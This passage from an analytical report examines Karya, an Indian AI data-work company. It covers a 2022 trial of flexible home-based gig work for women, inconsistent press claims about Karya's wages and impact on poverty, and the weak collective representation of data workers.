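The strongest evidence about the effects of Karya's work comes from the 2022 trial. Ho and colleagues recruited 1,670 women in and around Kolkata who could read Hindi or Bengali, had access to an Android phone, and were outside the labour force. Sixty-nine percent had never worked for pay. The researchers did not mention a possible job during recruitment, to avoid attracting only women who wanted one.

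They then offered 1,250 of the women a month of part-time work, mostly reading sentences into a phone, and made no offer to the other 420. J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*, a summary from a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that 415 women were offered work in a neighbourhood office and 835 were offered work at home, in four groups of about 209. These groups differed in whether a woman could choose her own hours and whether she could look after children while working. Every woman offered work could earn up to 4,000 rupees (about $50) for the month.

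Only 14.6% of the women offered office work started, compared with 48% of those given the most flexible offer. About half of the increase came from being able to work at home, and the rest from being able to look after children while working. Being able to choose their hours made no significant difference.

Working at home made the women less productive. The researchers unexpectedly offered some of the women who had accepted office jobs the option of working at home instead. These women were about 20% slower and 4% less accurate than those who stayed in the office, apparently because of interruptions. Since they were paid per task, working more slowly meant they earned less per hour.

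Two to three months later, the researchers made every participant a second random offer of data work, sewing or jewellery making. Women whose first job had been more flexible than the second were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to start the new one than women who had received no first offer. This suggests that work at home can lead women to take less flexible jobs, although the result is only borderline significant.

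Karya and Mulago have both overstated these findings. Karya's website describes a threefold increase in women taking up "formal jobs", but every job in the trial was a month of piece-rate work. Mulago claims that Karya's model makes workers 18 percentage points more likely to apply for formal jobs, but Ho and colleagues measured whether women started the jobs they were offered, and the later effect was a third of that size. Mulago may have confused this with another result in the paper, that the children of women who received an offer were 18 points more likely to say their mother had worked in the past month.

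The trial also tested flexibility rather than fair pay, since every group earned the same rate per task. Two of the same economists did vary the wage in another experiment, in Mumbai. Raising the monthly offer from 5,000 to 24,000 rupees increased the share of women who took the job by only 7 percentage points, about a quarter of the effect of flexibility. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers could therefore make up for the lower productivity of home workers by paying them less. Higher pay benefits the women who take these jobs, but a company that lets them work at home may not need to offer it to recruit them.

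## How the press has presented Karya and what that leaves out

Most of what Karya's workers have told the press appears in three articles, which TIME, Bloomberg and the Indian website The Better India published in 2023 and around 2024. Other outlets have mostly repeated earlier coverage or interviewed the founders.

Billy Perrigo, who had exposed Sama's pay on the OpenAI contract, wrote the most careful of the three for TIME in the summer of 2023. When Chopra first told him about Karya, his "immediate instinct was skepticism", because Sama had also begun as an anti-poverty nonprofit. Perrigo wanted to know whether Karya could be a model for the industry and whether it could grow.

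Perrigo spent two days with workers in southern Karnataka, who told him what they had earned and what they needed it for, often medical debt. One student had assumed that Karya was a scam, because villagers often receive texts offering to multiply any deposit by ten. Perrigo also reported facts that weakened Chopra's case: the project offered only six hours of work, grants paid the staff, nobody had reached the $1,500 cap, and none of the workers he met had received royalties. He told Chopra that it would take much more to change these people's lives. Chopra replied that a government transcription project would soon give them "significantly more" work, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

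The dozen workers Perrigo met in the village of Chilukavadi had all started within the past week, so they couldn't tell him how Karya handled complaints or what happened when a project ended. Karya's co-founder Vivek Seshadri was also in the room for at least part of the visit, and few people would criticise an employer who is present, has just paid them well and may soon offer them more work.

TIME also profiled Chopra for TIME100 AI, its list of influential people in the field. In three paragraphs, TIME repeated the $5 minimum and said that Karya pays workers again "every time a company licenses" their data, but it left out all of the limits Perrigo had reported. Even a profile that short had room for a sentence saying that the work was occasional.

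### One wage, several descriptions

Bloomberg published its report in November 2023, and The Star republished it in Malaysia as *Google and Microsoft bet on 27-year-old Stanford alum to make AI work*. The report opens with Preethi P., a woman in the village of Agara who normally earned less than $1 a day mending clothes. The Indian news channel Bharat Express then reworded the story, without crediting Bloomberg, as *Meet the 27-year-old Indian that Microsoft and Google are banking on*. In that version, Preethi made 4,500 rupees ($54) in three days, which would match Karya's stated rate if she worked for about ten hours.

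Bloomberg and TIME disagreed about two important details. TIME reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the minimum wage, while Bloomberg presented a similar rate as the maximum, writing that Karya offered "as much as 20 times" the minimum wage. Bloomberg also wrote that technology companies would pay more for Karya's better data, whereas TIME reported that Karya sold at the market rate. If clients paid extra for quality, high wages could partly fund themselves, but Chopra's account in 2025 supports TIME's version.

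In The Better India's *The Startup Helping Indians Reap the Benefits of AI*, Chopra gave a third description of Karya's pay, saying it was 50% higher than the industry's. NITI Aayog gives the same figure. If Karya's 450 rupees an hour is 50% above the norm, its competitors pay about 300 rupees. That is ten times what the men in Mumbai told Chopra they earned in 2017, and far from TIME's description of the industry's wages as "close to the legal minimum". Chopra may have been comparing different tasks, but the article doesn't explain the figure.

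The Better India also quoted Chopra as saying that Karya's workers had completed "35 million hours of paid data". At $5 an hour, that would have cost $175 million, more than 200 times what Karya had paid out by mid-2023. He probably said, or meant to say, 35 million tasks, since Karya reported 42 million tasks at the end of 2024.

NDTV profiled Chopra in February 2026 to promote its AI summit, where he was due to speak. It credited Forbes for the claim about the minimum wage and The Better India for the story of Swarnalata Nayak, an artisan in Odisha who earned 4,000 rupees in a week. NDTV wrote that this was far more than she had previously made in a month. But Nayak had said only that craft wages could fall as low as 1,000 rupees a month, which sounds like a bad month rather than a normal one. Her story was also about two years old by then.

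Marketplace interviewed Seshadri in August 2023 but did not speak to any workers. Its host, Lily Jamali, asked how Karya would avoid becoming exploitative as it grew, and Seshadri replied, "We would rather fail." He also said that two programmes to help workers move on from data work, Karya Learn and Karya Grow, were already in progress. Karya says Karya Learn began in February 2025, a year and a half after the interview.

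Microsoft, one of Karya's clients, gave more information about hours than some news outlets did. Its *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* describes a worker named Bokale who earned 2,000 rupees for about five hours' work over 11 days. Microsoft had good reason to flatter its supplier, but it gave readers enough information to see that this was a small supplement to her income.

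Du and Okolo (2025) were more careful about wages in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They wrote that Karya was "promising fair wages", which is a reasonable way to describe pay they had not investigated. But they also called Karya "an ethical alternative", which assumes that it keeps the promise.

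There appears to be no independent reporting from 2025 or 2026 based on interviews with Karya's workers. Karya's workforce has grown more than sixfold since Perrigo's visit, and in 2025 it began to move into first-person video for robot developers. Reporters have examined this kind of work at Instawork, an American staffing company operating in Bengaluru, Karya's home city. In *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, Kava and Sigamany found that Instawork was paying stallholders to wear head-mounted cameras, and that workers complained of shifting pay.

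Most of the recent testimony about Karya comes from workers the organisation chose to feature. Even some of them want more work. The woman in Andhra Pradesh who earned $2,762 told Karya, "I only hope more opportunities come".

### The claim about extreme poverty

In 2023 Chopra told TIME that data work was the quickest way to move millions of people out of poverty "if done right". An undated speaker biography, *Manu Chopra*, from the conference organiser INK Talks, presents this hope as an achievement. It states, without giving a source, that over three years "his work has moved over 100,000 rural Indians out of extreme ...".

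Karya lists the INK Conference among its events for September 2023. If the biography dates from then, its claim covers more than three times as many people as had worked for Karya by that time. Karya did not reach 100,000 workers until May 2025. If the biography was written later, Karya may have had enough workers to match the number, but the claim still could not be true, because registered workers have earned less than $30 each on average.

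The number may have begun as a count of people reached. In March 2025 Chopra said only that Karya had brought "digital work opportunities" to over 100,000 people. Echoing Green, which funds social entrepreneurs, has a nearly identical biography, *Manu Chopra*, that credits him with bringing people "supplementary income", which is much easier to defend. Sama used to make a similar claim about 50,000 people, so Karya has good reason to correct this one.

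### What a good supplier cannot settle

Press coverage tends to present Karya as a good supplier and others, such as Sama, as bad ones. Chopra encourages this when he says most data companies are unethical. The contrast is fair on pay, but reporters give little attention to the companies that buy the data. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, used public information to link Amazon to 18 data suppliers, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher. Microsoft can therefore buy from Karya while using other suppliers that pay far less.

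Press coverage also makes workers look as if they can only wait for a better employer. Joan Kinyua is the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which represents people who label data, moderate content and transcribe recordings. In a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, she said that workers organised because someone could work for a full month, go unpaid and have nobody to report it to. She wants things that a good hourly rate does not provide by itself: medical cover, holidays, protection from arbitrary account closures, and information about who the client is and what her work will be used to build.

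Kinyua prefers to name technology companies publicly because she thinks the law has failed to hold them accountable. She said a 2024 Kenyan business law lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the technology company behind it. If she is right, future workers may be unable to sue a technology company as the Facebook moderators sued Meta. A claim against the outsourcing firm alone might be worth little if the firm goes into liquidation, as Sama did.

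Bad publicity can also hurt workers, as it may have when Sama dropped the OpenAI contract. But Sama raised basic pay within months of receiving a score of zero from Fairwork. Publicity seems most useful when it comes with specific demands that a company can meet without leaving.

Du and Okolo describe a wider range of pressure on companies, including lawsuits against Meta in Ghana and a Colombian government investigation of Teleperformance, a contractor for TikTok. They call this case-by-case approach "whack-a-mole" and argue for regulation, including collective bargaining protections. Their article mentions Karya in a single sentence, alongside unions and advocacy groups, which seems about right for one response among several.

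### Why data workers in India find it harder to organise

BehanBox's *India’s AI Boom Runs On Women’s Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour*, published in February 2026, explains why India has seen less collective action than Kenya. Sama's moderators worked together in large offices in Nairobi, where they could compare conditions. Indian data work is spread across homes, small offices and layers of subcontractors. UNITE, a technology workers' union in Chennai, has some data taggers as members, but Alagunambi, an organiser with the union, said it was hard even to find out where large-scale data work was taking place. Many workers also see the job as a first step towards a prestigious career in IT.

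Some Indian workers who do share a workplace have resisted the recording of factory work to train robots, as Yadav (2026) reported in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*.

Karya faces a difficult trade-off. Working from home on a phone was a large part of what attracted women to the jobs in the West Bengal trial, but it also means workers may never meet.

One of the women BehanBox interviewed does work much like Karya's. Muskan, a former teacher in Mumbai, records scripts at home for a women's health chatbot that a local nonprofit is building with the Gates Foundation. She much prefers the job to teaching, which required her to get up at four in the morning, and says it "gives me peace". But she pays for her own mobile data, and she paid for a doctor when the work gave her eye strain and back pain, costs that an employer would normally cover. The job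 may last another three to six months.

Indian law gives Karya's workers little protection. According to BehanBox, the new labour codes treat gig workers as independent contractors, so they have no automatic right to a minimum wage, maternity benefits or a safe workplace. India Development Review's *Counted, yet excluded* adds that the codes do not recognise homes as workplaces. Karya therefore probably pays a multiple of the minimum wage by choice. If it cut its rates below the minimum, its workers might have no legal claim to the difference.

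Karnataka, the state where Karya is based, introduced an online complaints system for platform gig workers in May 2026, according to Chambers' *Digitizing Justice*. It is unclear whether data workers can use it. BehanBox found that recent laws for gig workers focused on jobs tied to a location and did not mention data workers.

### Whether Karya's workers have a collective voice

There is no public sign that Karya's workers have a union, an association or elected representatives. Karya commits to informed consent and a complaints process. A good complaints process could help a worker recover a missing payment, but it would not let workers negotiate pay rates or how Karya shares out work when there is too little for everyone, which may matter more to them.

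Someone who gets five hours of work in total has little reason to join a union. The case for representation is stronger for the 5,000 people Karya plans to offer frequent work to, because they will depend more on the work.

*Sama (AI)* sets out Fairwork's two tests of representation for AI suppliers. A company must assure "freedom of association and the expression of worker voice" and support democratic governance. Fairwork (2025) applied similar tests to 16 online work platforms. Six passed the test on freedom of association, and none passed the one on collective governance or bargaining. The six passes are modest evidence of workers' power, since Appen and Upwork passed by having modern slavery policies that acknowledge the right to organise.

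Fairwork does not appear to have assessed Karya. Karya was not one of the 16 platforms, nor one of the data suppliers (Sama, Appen and Humans in the Loop) that Fairwork (2025) named in a report on Sama. This doesn't count against Karya, since Fairwork may never have invited it. But Fairwork gives priority to rating platforms that are especially large or that claim to treat workers fairly, and Karya has made that claim since it was founded.

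Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) suggests what an assessment could reveal. It covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian data company with about 55 contractors, most of them in Ukraine. Fairwork surveyed 23 workers, interviewed eight of them in confidence and paid them all for their time. It found that Tinkogroup paid more than the minimum wage, but average earnings of about $387 a month were below a living wage. Tinkogroup made 15 changes during the evaluation, including giving workers the right to refuse distressing tasks, but they still had no formal collective representation at the end.
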